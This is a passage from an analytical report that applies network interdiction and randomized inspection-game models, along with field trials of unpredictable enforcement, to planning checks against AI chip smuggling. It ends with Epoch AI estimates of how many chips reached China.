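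The weighted sum can also miss some of the best plans. At the variant prices, no value of λ produces the best plans for 1 or 2 units, because spending either nothing or at least 3 always gives a better weighted sum. Royset and Wood find the missing plans by searching through cuts that are close to the smallest. They tested the method on 14 problems built from the roads of Maryland, Virginia and Washington, D.C., with 3,672 nodes and about 10,000 arcs. A laptop traced each curve to within 1% in under nine seconds.

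### Uncertain capacities and imperfect checks

All these calculations assume that the inspector knows each route's capacity, which is hard even to define for an illegal trade. Cormican suggests that the capacity of a drug route may be the most that traffickers can move without attracting police attention, or may depend on how many boats and crews they have. Under the first definition, a chip reseller's capacity would be the number of servers it can order before a supplier becomes suspicious. Nobody outside the trade knows these numbers, and analysts have to estimate even the total volume of smuggling.

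Small errors in the capacity estimates can change which route to close. Suppose the inspector thinks the reseller route might instead be able to carry 250 and the cloud route 120. With those figures, closing the cloud route would leave 350 rather than 250, and closing the reseller route would leave 220 rather than 300. An inspector who wants the best worst case should now close the reseller route, because that leaves at most 300 under either set of figures.

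Gupta and colleagues applied this worst-case rule to the 230 of their 2,560 generated drug-trafficking networks that best matched the traffic data. The first few checks reduced the flow steeply, but the best places for them varied most between networks when the budget was small. Even so, a single plan chosen for all 230 networks did nearly as well at low budgets as plans made for each network separately, though it fell behind at higher budgets. Some locations appeared repeatedly in the best plans across networks and budgets, so they are probably the safest places to start.

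Using average capacities can underestimate the flow. In one test network in *Successive Quadratic Upper-Bounding for Discrete Mean-Risk Minimization and Network Interdiction* (2017), the flow without any checks had a 5% chance of being more than double the figure calculated from average capacities.

Checks on chips also rarely close an arc completely. In 1998, Wood, Morton and Cormican published a version in which each check either works or fails at random, and the inspector minimises the expected flow. If a check on the cloud route worked half the time, it would remove 100 on average. One on the reseller route that worked nine times in ten would remove 135, so the reseller would again be the better choice. A second check on the same route also becomes useful in this version, because it may work when the first one fails.

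A check may instead remove part of an arc's capacity, in which case its effect depends on whether the arc has spare capacity. Cutting the server maker's arc by 30%, from 500 to 350, would not reduce the evader's flow, but cutting the cloud route by 30% would reduce it by 60.

The basic model also leaves out the value of lawful trade. In it, the two arcs of the cloud route are equally good places for a check, although closing the first would deprive the operator of servers for all its customers and closing the second would affect only the restricted user. The high price of the shared check represents this harm only crudely. Cormican notes that the budget constraint can cover several kinds of resource, so an analyst could add a second limit, Σ hₖxₖ ≤ H, where hₖ is the lawful trade that a check on arc k would stop and H is the most the government will accept.

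### Several goods, and chips that pile up

Counting everything in H100-equivalents treats compute as one good. In a multicommodity model, several goods or buyers share the same arcs. Wood's program extends to this case, but the max-flow min-cut theorem does not hold in general. The smallest cut is still an upper limit on the total flow, but the largest achievable flow may be below that limit because the goods share the arcs' capacity.

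*On the Bicriterion Maximum Flow Network Interdiction Problem* (Schäfer, Ruzika and colleagues, 2020) studies a simpler version with two capacities on each arc and two flows that don't compete for space. The inspector wants to reduce both flows. In the example, one flow could be all compute and the other only the chips that the restricted user takes possession of, which excludes the cloud route. Closing the cloud route leaves 250 of each, while closing the reseller leaves 300 of compute but only 100 of chips. Neither plan is better on both counts, so the inspector has to decide which flow matters more. Schäfer and colleagues prove that the two-flow problem is NP-complete even if all the routes run side by side and every check costs the same, a case that is trivial with one flow.

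Possession matters because chips last. If a diverted chip works for at least three years and the cloud operator can rent out 200 at any one time, the two plans change places after the first year:

| Year | Compute in use, cloud route closed | Compute in use, reseller closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 300 |
| 2 | 500 | 400 |
| 3 | 750 | 500 |

The flow model's choice of the cloud route is therefore right for an inspector who cares about the coming year, but not for one who cares about the next three years.

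Chips in storage cause a similar problem. Suppose the reseller already has 300 in a warehouse when the checks begin. Closing the arc into the reseller wouldn't reduce deliveries for two years, because the reseller could keep delivering 150 a year from stock, whereas closing the arc out of the reseller would stop them at once. In the steady-flow model, the two checks have the same effect. The model also leaves out the possibility that a buyer who expects new rules will stock up before they take effect.

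Analysts can model stocks with a flow over time, in which goods take time to travel and can wait at nodes. *A special case of maximum flow over time with network changes* (2026) shows that the standard model is the special case in which travel takes no time. *Generalized Flows over Time* (2026) describes Ford and Fulkerson's method, which turns such a problem into an ordinary flow problem on a larger network. That network has a copy of every node for each period, and an arc from each copy to the next represents goods in storage. Three years of monthly periods would turn the example's six nodes into 216, which is still small. Analysts could then use Wood's program to choose the checks, provided each check closed every later copy of its arc.

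Warehouses can help an evader who ships several kinds of goods, even if the checks never change. *A tight bound on the speed-up through storage for quickest multi-commodity flows* (Groß and Skutella, 2014) shows that letting goods wait on the way can get all of them through in close to half the time. Waiting usually gains nothing when there is only one kind of good.

The network may also change. *Multi-Period Max Flow Network Interdiction with Restructuring* (2022) models sex trafficking. After the inspector closes arcs, the evader can add new ones, each of which opens after a delay, and the model adds up the flow over all periods. Suppose a smuggler could replace a closed reseller within a year but needed three years to find another willing cloud operator. Closing the reseller would then prevent deliveries of 150, while closing the cloud route would prevent the use of 200 for three years.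 The evader can also see which route to replace if a check stays in one place.

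## Why should inspections be random, and how should the odds be set?

In the models so far, the evader sees every check before choosing a route. That is reasonable if the checks never move, because smugglers can watch, ask around, or learn from losing a shipment. But an inspector who moves a team around can publish the general plan and still keep each day's destination secret, so the evader knows only the odds of meeting the team on each route.

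### What an evader does with a fixed plan

Suppose the inspector in the example has one team, which covers one route at a time and catches everything on it. The evader sends a single load that fills the chosen route. The reseller can carry 150, the cloud operator 200 and the front company 100, again in thousands of H100-equivalents. If the team always inspects the cloud route, the evader uses the reseller and gets 150. This is the best fixed plan, because if the team always inspects another route, the evader uses the cloud operator and gets 200.

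The evader gets 150 only because the inspector has to move first. If the evader had to pick a route first and the inspector could see it, the inspector would send the team there and nothing would get through. The inspector can reduce this disadvantage by using a mixed strategy, which means choosing among actions at random with set probabilities.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the inspector chooses the strategy that leaves it best off after the evader has made its best reply. The inspector also has to commit to the odds, even when some visits seem pointless. If the team quietly stops its rare trips to the front company, the evader will eventually notice and send loads through it.

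### Deriving the odds

A load of size v on a route that the team inspects with probability p brings the evader (1 − p)v on average. If one route offered more than the others, the evader would take it, and the inspector could reduce the loss by moving some probability there. At the best odds, all three routes must therefore offer the same average, V:

150(1 − p₁) = 200(1 − p₂) = 100(1 − p₃) = V,

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the odds for the reseller, the cloud operator and the front company. Each of these odds equals 1 − V/v, and together they must add up to 1:

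3 − V(1/150 + 1/200 + 1/100) = 1.

The sum in brackets is 13/600, so V = 1,200/13, or about 92. Substituting this into 1 − V/v gives the inspector's odds. The last column of the table gives the evader's best odds if the two sides choose at the same time.

| Route | Load | Inspector's odds | Average that gets through | Evader's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller | 150 | 38% | 92 | 31% |
| Cloud operator | 200 | 54% | 92 | 23% |
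| Front company | 100 | 8% | 92 | 46% |

Random inspection therefore cuts the expected loss from 150 to 92. If the team visited each route a third of the time, the evader would use the cloud operator and get 133 on average. So inspecting at random with equal odds reduces the loss by only 17, and getting the odds right reduces it by another 41.

The evader's odds follow from the same reasoning in reverse. An evader who used the cloud route too often would draw the team there, so the evader has to make every route equally worth inspecting, which means using the small routes more. Nearly half the loads go through the front company, but it would account for only about one in eight of the loads caught, because the team hardly ever inspects it. An agency that set priorities by counting past seizures would conclude that the front company mattered little.

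Nehme (2009), in *Two-Person Games for Stochastic Network Interdiction*, describes a rule by Powell that reaches the same kind of answer step by step. The defender protects the most valuable target until it is no more attractive than the second, then protects both until they are no more attractive than the third, and so on until the resources run out. In the example, inspecting the cloud route with odds of 25% brings its average down to the reseller's 150. Odds of 50% on the cloud route and 33% on the reseller bring both down to the front company's 100. The inspector then spreads the remaining 17% over all three. If the front company could carry only 80, the odds on the other two routes would add up to 100% before their averages fell that low, so the team should never inspect the front company.

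The inspector should choose each visit at random, independently of earlier visits. A fixed thirteen-week rota with five visits to the reseller, seven to the cloud operator and one to the front company would have the right proportions. But after the visit to the front company, the evader would know that route was safe until the next rota began.

The inspector loses nothing by publishing the odds here, because the game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. By the minimax theorem, if both sides can choose at random, the result of such a game is the same whichever side reveals its odds first. The Stackelberg equilibrium therefore gives the inspector the same odds as a Nash equilibrium, in which both sides choose at the same time and neither could gain by changing its strategy alone.

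### Odds on a larger network

A large network can have too many routes to list. Washburn and Wood's *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* avoids listing them when the inspector only wants to maximize the chance of detecting the evader, whatever the size of the load. The inspector watches one arc. If the evader crosses arc k while the inspector is watching it, the inspector detects the evader with known probability aₖ.

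The inspector can spread inspections over the arcs of any cut, setting the odds pₖ so that the detection chance pₖaₖ is the same number D on every arc. Since the odds add up to 1, D = 1/Σ(1/aₖ). Every route crosses the cut, so the evader faces a detection chance of at least D. The best cut has the smallest Σ(1/aₖ), and a standard minimum-cut calculation finds it with 1/aₖ as each arc's capacity.

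The inspector can't do better than this. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, D = 1/F, where F is the largest flow in this network. If the evader chooses routes in proportion to that flow, the chance of using arc k is at most (1/aₖ)/F. Inspecting any arc therefore succeeds with probability at most 1/F.

Nehme points out that the odds of inspecting a place are inversely proportional to the chance that an inspection there finds a diverted load, so the team spends more time where its inspections are less reliable. Suppose an inspection always finds a diverted load at the reseller but only half the time at the cloud operator or the front company. The values of 1/aₖ are then 1, 2 and 2, so the team should visit the three with odds of 20%, 40% and 40%. This gives a 20% chance of detection on every route.

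The same calculation shows when an upstream check is worth using. An inspection on the shared arc into the server maker could replace the inspections at the reseller and the cloud operator, whose values of 1/aₖ add up to 3. It would be better only if it found a diverted load more than a third of the time. A register of chip identities with no later inspections would not meet that threshold.

### Several teams, and teams that differ

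With two teams, the odds in the example add up to 2 instead of 1, and the expected loss falls from 92 to 46. The best fixed plan for two teams would let 100 through. Setting the odds for each place is still easy in a network this small. Larger networks are harder because a mixed strategy may assign a probability to any combination of places, and twenty teams can be placed at forty stations in about 138 billion ways.

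*Optimal Interdiction of Illegal Network Flow*, by Guo, An and colleagues, addresses how to set the odds with a model of drug smuggling across the southern US border. In 2009 the Border Patrol had 39 tactical checkpoints there, which it could open and close from day to day, but had staff for only a few at a time. In the model, each open checkpoint catches a fixed share of the drugs that pass it. The smuggler knows the odds that each checkpoint will be open and divides the drugs among routes, keeping the amount on each road low enough to avoid suspicion.

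Their algorithm resembles Israeli and Wood's route-listing method, except that it builds two lists, one of team placements and one of routes. It solves the small game made from those lists, then searches for an unlisted placement or route that would help either side, and stops when there are none. Finding the best new placement is NP-hard, but placing teams one at a time, each where it helps most, achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction.

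Guo and colleagues tested the method on simulated road networks with up to 60 nodes. The odds it set beat three simpler rules, including equal odds at every station, even when smugglers misjudged the odds by up to 20%. The simulated smugglers optimised, so the results measure the value of good odds only against opponents who do the same.

*Randomized Max-Vertex-Coverage Interdiction under Matroid Constraints* (Wang and Wang, 2026) considers a follower whose problem is too hard to solve exactly, which may be true of a buyer coordinating many purchases. Its method uses each node's overall chance of protection instead of listing every combination of protected nodes. It guarantees that the follower gets at most twice as much as under the best possible protection plan.

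Inspection teams also differ in quality. A crew that tests the chips in a server will catch more than an official who reads the export papers. *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources*, by McCann and Dahan, models an inspector with detectors of varying quality and an adversary who hides items of varying value in places of limited size. Neither side knows exactly what the other has. The solution sorts the places into zones. The inspector sends the best detectors to the zone with the most hidden value per place and rotates them so that every place there faces the same chance of detection.

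For example, suppose an agency monitors two similar resellers. It can send a crew that catches 90% of diverted servers to one, and use a document check that catches 30% at the other. If it flips a coin each time to decide which reseller gets the crew, diversion through either one has a 60% chance of being caught. If the crew always goes to the same reseller, the evader can use the other one and face only a 30% chance.

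McCann and Dahan also prove that the inspector gains nothing by hiding the quality of its detectors, because neither side's best strategy depends on that quality. Better information about the adversary does help. Using United Nations seizure records and container traffic, they estimate that reducing uncertainty about drug shipments could raise the value of seizures by up to $20.04 million a year at ports in California and $7.38 million in Florida. These figures come from the model, not actual inspections, but an agency could use the same calculation to compare the price of intelligence with that of another team.

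### When random choice gains nothing

The gain from random inspection depends on whether the evader has to choose between routes. *On the power of randomization in network interdiction* (Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin, 2013) studies an evader who can send goods along many routes at once. It proves that if the inspector removes Γ arcs, the best fixed plan lets through at most Γ + 1 times as much as the best random plan does on average. With one arc, random choice can therefore at most halve the flow.

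The proof that the limit can't be lowered uses a network that can be illustrated with the chip trade. Ten couriers each bring one server to a warehouse, and two freight firms can each carry everything onward. Stopping one courier lets nine servers through. Stopping one freight firm achieves nothing if the evader knows which one, because the other can take the whole load. If the inspector tosses a coin to decide which firm to stop, and the evader has to assign the servers to firms beforehand, an average of five get through. As the number of couriers grows, the number of servers that get through when one courier is stopped approaches twice the average under the coin toss.

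The example network is at the other extreme. If the evader fills all three routes at once, no random plan does better than the flow model's solution of closing the cloud route every time, because inspecting any other route would catch less. Random inspection therefore works well against a small smuggler with one load and a choice of brokers, but against a buyer that fills every route, the inspector should keep the team on the largest one.

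Bertsimas and colleagues also show that an inspector who chooses at random does as well, on average, as one who sees the evader's flow before picking which arcs to remove. When the inspector can remove only one arc, a linear program finds the best odds, but the general problem is NP-hard.

### Different aims, penalties and careless evaders

The inspector and the evader may value the same load differently. Suppose the inspector counts a cloud load as only 100, because the government could have the customer's account closed later, while the evader still values it at 200. The odds that make the evader indifferent between routes stay the same, since they depend only on the evader's values. But the inspector now expects to lose 46 if the evader picks the cloud route and 92 if the evader picks any other. By inspecting the cloud route very slightly less often, the inspector can make it the evader's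 best choice and lose only about 46.

This works only if the evader knows the odds. If the two sides chose at the same time, the inspector's expected loss in equilibrium would be 75. Revealing a strategy can therefore help, and Nehme cites a similar result by Zhuang and Bier for defences against terrorism. Revealing a strategy never helps in a zero-sum game, however. The inspector also needs a good estimate of what each route is worth to the evader, since an error could steer the load to a route that is worse for the inspector.

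With a penalty, the inspector can aim to prevent loads from being sent rather than to catch them. If a caught evader loses the load and also pays a penalty worth F, the expected gain is (1 − p)v − pF. Sending the load is no longer worthwhile once p reaches v/(v + F). With a penalty worth 300, the inspector needs odds of 33% on the reseller, 40% on the cloud route and 25% on the front company. These add up to 98%, so one team can deter loads on all three routes. A penalty worth 100 would reduce the evader's expected gain from 92 to 62 but would not stop the shipment.

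Deterrence works only if the evader believes in both the odds of inspection and the penalty. It is doubtful that chip smugglers do, since charges can take years. An inspector who can't make the penalty credible has to rely on catching the goods.

Some evaders also choose badly, and the calculated odds, which protect the inspector against a clever opponent, don't take advantage of that. If the evader in the example picked each route a third of the time without thinking about inspections, a team that always inspected the cloud route would let 83 through on average. A team using the calculated odds would let 92 through, as it would whatever the evader chose.

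How quickly offenders learn where the police are matters for the same reason. If they learn slowly, the police can catch more of them by staying at the busiest spot. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) estimated that drunk drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan learned very fast about police checkpoints on their favourite road. Chip smugglers may learn even faster, because a broker who handles many shipments can compare what happened to each.

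### Tests in the field

Security games apply this theory to guards and patrols. Los Angeles International Airport began using one in 2007 to randomise its road checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshal Service and Coast Guard later adopted similar systems. Attacks on airports and ports are too rare for before-and-after counts to show much about whether the schedules work. Trials of unpredictable enforcement against more common offences provide better measurements, although these trials did not use odds calculated from a game.

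In the Rajasthan trial, Banerjee and colleagues worked with 223 police stations in 2010 and 2011. They assigned some stations at random to hold evening checkpoints at the best spot for catching drunk drivers, and others to rotate among the best three spots on random days. A third group held no special checkpoints. Across all the stations with checkpoints, accidents at night fell by 17% and deaths at night by 25%. (The abstract credits these figures to rotation alone, but the results section gives them as the average for both methods.)

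Most of the improvement came from rotating the checkpoints. Night accidents fell by 35% and night deaths by 36% around police stations that rotated their checkpoints, while fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. The difference between the two methods was statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths. At fixed checkpoints but not rotating ones, police caught fewer drunk drivers per night as the checks became more frequent, which suggests that drivers were avoiding the fixed checkpoints by taking other roads.

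However, rotation both made the checks harder to predict and put police on three roads instead of one. A trial in Chile separates timing from place more clearly. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the national fisheries agency during the September ban on selling hake, an overfished species. Inspectors visited some groups of market stalls on a regular schedule and others at unpredictable times, while researchers posing as shoppers tried to buy the fish.

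Unpredictable visits reduced the availability of illegal hake by 19.2 percentage points compared with markets that had no intervention. Predictable visits reduced it by 6.0 points, a drop that could have been chance. The difference between the two schedules was statistically significant (p = 0.036). This is the most direct evidence here that inspectors should keep their timing secret. If the owner can predict the dates, it is also a reason to doubt "periodic" audits like those in the Chip Security Act (US legislation on tracking exported chips).

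Both trials compared unpredictable checks with predictable ones, but neither compared calculated odds with equal odds, which produced most of the gain in the example. The trials also involved many small offenders, who had little money to spend on learning the inspectors' plans. A chip broker with a large shipment at stake could afford to bribe someone who knows the schedule.

The Chilean vendors also learned to deceive the inspectors. Some hid the fish in coolers behind the stall, and others put it on ice and claimed to have bought it before the ban. Across all schedules, enforcement alone cut open sales of fresh hake by 17.8 points, but its effect on sales of any kind was smaller and not statistically significant. More frequent visits seemed to work less well than less frequent ones, though that difference could have been chance (p = 0.280). Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak suggest that more frequent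 visits gave vendors more chances to learn the inspectors' habits.

In the model, the team catches everything on the route it inspects. An evader who can stage an inspection, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case, lowers the catch rate without changing routes. An inspector can make staging harder by also picking at random which servers to open and which chips to test, and by choosing them only after the team arrives.

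## How can an inspector plan without knowing who will evade or what they can see?

The inspector in the earlier models knows where the evader starts, where the goods are going and how well each check works. But the planners who placed radiation detectors around the former Soviet Union could not know who would steal nuclear material, from which site, or for which buyer.

The US Department of Energy set up the Second Line of Defense in 1998 to give foreign border guards detectors for material that had already got past the guards at a nuclear site. According to GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2006), the programme had equipped 83 border sites in Russia, Greece and Lithuania by the end of fiscal year 2005, at a cost of about $130 million, and planned to reach about 350. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress.)

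In 2007, Morton, Pan and Saeger published a model for choosing such sites. UT Austin News' *Improving Detection of Nuclear Smuggling Goal of Computer Model of Mechanical Engineers* reports that Los Alamos National Laboratory used the basic version for four years to advise on where to put detectors in Russia and nearby countries. Equipping a single site could cost more than $1 million.

### Multiplying the chances

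In this model, an evader crosses arc k undetected with probability pₖ if the arc has no sensor, and with a lower probability qₖ if it has one. If detection on each arc is independent, the probability of completing a route undetected is the product of the probabilities on its arcs. For example, an evader who has a 0.8 probability of crossing each of three arcs undetected has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 probability of crossing all three undetected. A sensor that lowers the probability on one arc to 0.4 halves the total to 0.256.

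The evader looks for the route with the largest product. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, this is the shortest route when each arc has length −ln pₖ. A sensor adds ln(pₖ/qₖ) to the length of its arc. In the example, each check has a length of 0.223 and the sensor adds 0.693, so the route's length rises from 0.669 to 1.363. For a single known evader, the problem is the same as Israeli and Wood's, with −ln pₖ in place of cₖ and ln(pₖ/qₖ) in place of dₖ.

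### An evader who could be anyone

The inspector has to place the sensors before learning who the evader is. The model represents this with a list of possible evaders, each with an origin, a destination and a probability. If φₑ is the probability of evader e, and hₑ(x) is that evader's best chance of getting through plan x, the inspector's problem is

min over x Σ φₑhₑ(x), subject to Σ rₖxₖ ≤ R.

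The analyst can still use logarithms to find each evader's best route, but has to convert the results back into probabilities before averaging them, because averaging the logarithms would not give the logarithm of the average probability.

The list can cover more than geography. *Network deployment of radiation detectors with physics‐based detection probability calculations* (2011) also varies the material, its shielding and how the smuggler picks a route.

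For chips, the inspector may not know whether a buyer wants the hardware or only computing time. Suppose 60% of would-be evaders in the example network want the chips themselves, which they can get through the reseller with an 80% chance of success or through the front company with a 50% chance. The other 40% want only computing time, and succeed 70% of the time through the cloud operator. The inspector can put one check on the last arc of any route, which halves the chance of success there. (All these figures are invented.)

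| Route checked | Success of buyers who want chips | Success of buyers who want computing time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 70% | 76% |
| Reseller | 50% (through the front company) | 70% | 58% |
| Cloud | 80% | 35% | 62% |
| Front company | 80% | 70% | 76% |

The reseller is the best place for the check. If the inspector could find out what each buyer wanted before placing the check, they would check the reseller for one kind of buyer and the cloud operator for the other, and the average would fall to 44%. A second check would also lower the average to 44%, so in this case good intelligence about buyers is as useful as doubling the number of checks.

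The table also shows why an inspector can't score each site separately and pick the highest-scoring ones. A check on the front company alone achieves nothing, because buyers who want chips prefer the reseller. Once there is a check on the reseller, adding one on the front company lowers the average by another 6 percentage points.

The example is a small case of the single-country problem, in which all the sensors are on one border and every route crosses that border once. The analyst can then reduce the rest of the network to a table of each evader's best chance of success through each crossing. Even this version is NP-complete, as Nehme shows, but realistic cases are often manageable. In a test network with 136 road crossings into the continental United States from Canada and Mexico, Nehme found the best of about 425 trillion ways to place ten detectors.

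When an agency installs detectors over many years, the best plan for a later year may leave out sites it has already equipped. Nehme finds that for certain budgets, however, the best plans are quick to compute and nested, so each one includes every site in the plans for the smaller of these budgets. An agency could use those budgets as the stages of its installation.

### What the evader believes

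An evader's estimates of its chances on each route may be wrong, so Morton, Pan and Saeger give the evader and the inspector separate sets of probabilities. The evader picks the route that looks safest by its own figures, and the inspector works out the evader's real chance of getting through on that route. *Securing a border under asymmetric information* (2014) studies this version for a single border, on the reasonable assumption that the inspector's figures are probably more accurate. It also gives a more efficient program for solving the problem.

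The inspector therefore also has to decide whether to announce the check. Suppose a check on the reseller route cuts a buyer's chance of getting chips there from 80% to 40%. If the inspector announces it, the buyer switches to the front company and succeeds 50% of the time. Keeping it secret stops more attempts, because the buyer still expects an 80% chance at the reseller, goes there, and succeeds only 40% of the time.

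A weaker check gives the opposite result. Suppose it lowers the buyer's chance of success on the reseller route only to 60%. If the inspector hides the check, the buyer will use that route and succeed 60% of the time. But if the inspector can persuade the buyer that the check is as good as the stronger one, the buyer will switch to the front company and succeed only 50% of the time. So the inspector should hide a check that is harder to pass than the evader's next-best route, and advertise one that is easier to pass. By this logic, even a dummy detector is useful if smugglers believe it works.

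Announcing a check can also deter a buyer from trying, which a hidden check can't do unless the buyer suspects it is there. If the buyer gives up whenever it thinks its chance of success is below 60%, announcing the stronger check stops the attempt, because the best remaining route offers only a 50% chance.

A visible check can divert smugglers to another route, as it did in one case from the detector programme. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2016) describes two people with radioactive caesium-137 who avoided a border crossing because it had fixed monitors. They took a harder, roundabout route, and police arrested them as they tried to enter the country illegally.

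An inspector can mix the two approaches. In one of Nehme's models, the smuggler sees some of the detectors but not the others, which could represent decoys or secret upgrades to known detectors. Some of the border forces GAO visited used a similar mix, with fixed monitors at official crossings and detector vans for random checkpoints on roads near disputed borders.

### Checks that work only some of the time

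The flow model has the same kind of uncertainty when checks can fail. *Stochastic Network Interdiction* (Cormican, Morton and Wood, 1998) addresses this case, which is difficult because there are so many possible outcomes. Twenty checks can succeed or fail in more than a million combinations, each with its own maximum flow.

An analyst can avoid working through all the combinations by calculating an upper and a lower bound on the average flow. Suppose the inspector checks both arcs of the cloud route, which can carry 200, and each check stops everything half the time. Both checks fail a quarter of the time, so the true average flow is 50. For the upper bound, the analyst replaces each arc's uncertain capacity with its average of 100, which gives a flow of 100. For the lower bound, the analyst keeps each capacity at 200 but subtracts half a unit for each unit sent across a checked arc. Every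 unit crosses two checked arcs and so loses its full value, which gives a bound of 0.

The analyst can then narrow the gap between the high and low figures by splitting the problem into cases. Both methods give a flow of 0 if the first check works and 100 if it fails. Averaging the two cases gives 50 by either method, so the high and low figures now agree. On a larger network, the analyst keeps splitting until the gap is small enough. Cormican and colleagues report good results on networks with more than 100 nodes and 80 arcs open to checks.

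### When both sides learn

Smugglers who keep losing goods to a hidden check soon learn where it is. *An Evolving Asymmetric Game for Modeling Interdictor-Smuggler Problems* (Allain, 2016) simulates how the two sides adapt. A smuggler moves loads across a network of 16 nodes and 27 arcs for 20 rounds. After losing a load, the smuggler becomes warier of that arc, but this caution fades with time. New arcs also open during the game. The inspector sees only the parts of the network near its sensors and has to guess how much got past them.

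With two or three sensors, the inspector did best by making them all visible, which worked mainly by deterrence. With five, it did better by hiding three, so that the visible ones drove smugglers towards the hidden ones. In a second, deeper network, visible sensors were again best when the inspector had one or two, and a mixture was best when it had three. Hiding a good check was better in the single-buyer example above, but that buyer made only one attempt, while Allain's smuggler could remember where it had lost loads.

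Knowing more of the network helped surprisingly little. The share of arcs the inspector had discovered explained only about 10% of the variation in how much got through. To test for mistakes, Allain also included an arc that no smuggler could use, and the inspector wasted about 11% of its sensors on it.

Seizures were a poor guide to the amount smuggled. They explained about 60% of the variation across all runs on the first network, but only 23% in runs with three sensors. When all three were visible, seizures gave no information about the amount smuggled. The plans that deterred smugglers best often had the least informative seizures, so an agency that judged its checks by what they caught could abandon good ones. Allain's players follow simple rules on two invented networks, so the exact numbers of sensors at which the best mix changed probably don't carry over to the chip trade. The weak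 link between seizures and smuggling is more likely to carry over, because a deterred smuggler leaves nothing to seize on any network.

### How much the numbers matter for chips

Detection odds are easier to estimate for radiation detectors than for checks on chips, because physics determines much of a detector's performance. *Network deployment of radiation detectors* simulates radiation passing through shielding and cargo to estimate how likely a detector is to pick up a given material. No such calculation exists for how likely a customs officer is to spot a forged end-user statement. Epoch AI gives only a range for the overall chance of catching smuggled chips.

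Bad estimates don't always lead to a bad plan. The next table again compares checking the reseller with checking the cloud operator, changing one assumption at a time. The figures show how many percentage points each check takes off the evaders' average chance of success.

| Assumption changed | Check on reseller | Check on cloud | Better place |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 14 | Reseller |
| The reseller check catches everything | 18 | 14 | Reseller |
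| Every chance of success is a quarter lower | 13.5 | 10.5 | Reseller |
| The front-company route succeeds 60% of the time, not 50% | 12 | 14 | Cloud |
| Half the buyers want chips, not 60% | 15 | 17.5 | Cloud |

Perfecting the check at the reseller gains nothing, because buyers who want chips have already switched to the front company. The reseller stays the better place to monitor unless its check lets through more than about 57% of attempts. An error that scales all the chances equally also doesn't change the choice. But the choice does depend on how good the evader's other route is and on what buyers want, and the inspector can't learn either by testing the check. An agency with money for research should therefore spend some of it studying routes it doesn't yet monitor.

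Even in the two cases where the cloud operator is the better place, an inspector who stuck with the reseller would lose only 2 or 2.5 percentage points. The loss would be greater if errors were large enough to put one site far ahead of the other.

### When one insider defeats several checks

Multiplying the chances along a route is safe only if the checks fail independently. One corrupt employee can make them fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the evader has an insider who can defeat all three checks in the earlier example. With the sensor in place, the evader's chance of success is then

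0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.256 = 0.33,

compared with 0.256 if the checks were independent. Adding more checks of the same kind would never bring it below 0.1, because the insider would defeat those too.

Putting the sensor where the insider can't reach it helps more. An evader with an insider would then have a 0.4 chance of passing that check, and the overall chance of evasion would fall to 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.256 = 0.27. For chips, this is a reason not to rely on several records from the same firm. An employee who can falsify an order may also be able to prepare the warehouse for an inspection, as prosecutors allege people did with dummy servers in the Super Micro case.

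The detector programme faced the same problem. US officials told GAO in 2006 that they worried corrupt border guards might switch off the detectors or ignore alarms. They planned to send alarm data to national command centres and the border post at the same time, so that a smuggler would have to bribe people in both places. A chip register could work similarly if scans of serial numbers went to BIS without passing through the seller.

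Even an honest official may not act on an alarm. GAO's *Border Security* describes a test in which GAO investigators carried small amounts of radioactive material across the US border. According to an article quoted by Tanji, the alarms went off in both Texas and Washington state, but customs officers accepted counterfeit documents and let the investigators in. The model's q should therefore account for the response as well as the sensor. If a detector detects 90% of loads and officers stop half of those, 55% still get through. A location check that correctly reports a missing chip will have the same weakness if nobody follows up.

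### What the detector programme achieved

Nobody appears to have tested whether the model's recommended sites caught or deterred more smugglers than other sites would have. The closest thing to an evaluation is GAO's 2016 review of the programme, which by then was called Nuclear Smuggling Detection and Deterrence and had partners in 59 countries.

GAO's staff visited three of those countries and heard about many successes. Officers in one reported 21 smuggling cases and more than 50 convictions over ten years, many of which they credited to the American equipment and training, and described a seizure of weapons-grade uranium. These accounts show that the detectors sometimes worked, but not what share of smugglers got through or how many the police would have caught anyway. GAO concluded that the programme could not measure its progress and risked installing equipment "past the point of diminishing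 returns".

By then, the programme was choosing many of its sites using weighted scores. For large container ports, 75% of the score depended on how much of the cargo the equipment could scan and 25% on the threat. The method also accounted for shipping links between ports. But a score mostly measures how attractive a site is by itself, so planners who rely on it can overlook places like the front company, which become important only after smugglers leave another route.

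Politics caused a larger problem than anything in the model. About 45% of the sites were in Russia. After Russia ended most nuclear security cooperation in 2014, American officials no longer knew whether the detectors there were working. Fighting in Ukraine destroyed 29 monitors. The programme began looking for sites in other countries along the likely routes out of Russia. To cover countries that would not take part, it planned to equip airports one direct flight away, and it identified 22 of them in 17 other countries. If a country that resells chips refused to admit inspectors, BIS could similarly check shipments in the places that trade with it.

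## How are AI chips smuggled, and how much gets through?

To use the models, an inspector needs to know which routes smugglers take, how much each route carries, and how often checks detect smuggling. For chips, the evidence comes from court records, journalists' interviews with sellers, and a few estimates of the total. The court records are the most detailed, but most of the cases have no verdict yet, and they cover only the smugglers somebody noticed.

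### How much gets through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, smuggling would have supplied more than half of China's compute. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered the country, so it excludes those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres, a practice US rules generally allow.

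Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, one based on chips diverted from the lawful supply chain and the other on chips resold to buyers in China. The two totals should be about the same, because every smuggled chip has to go through both steps. Both estimates use Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and records the spread of the results.

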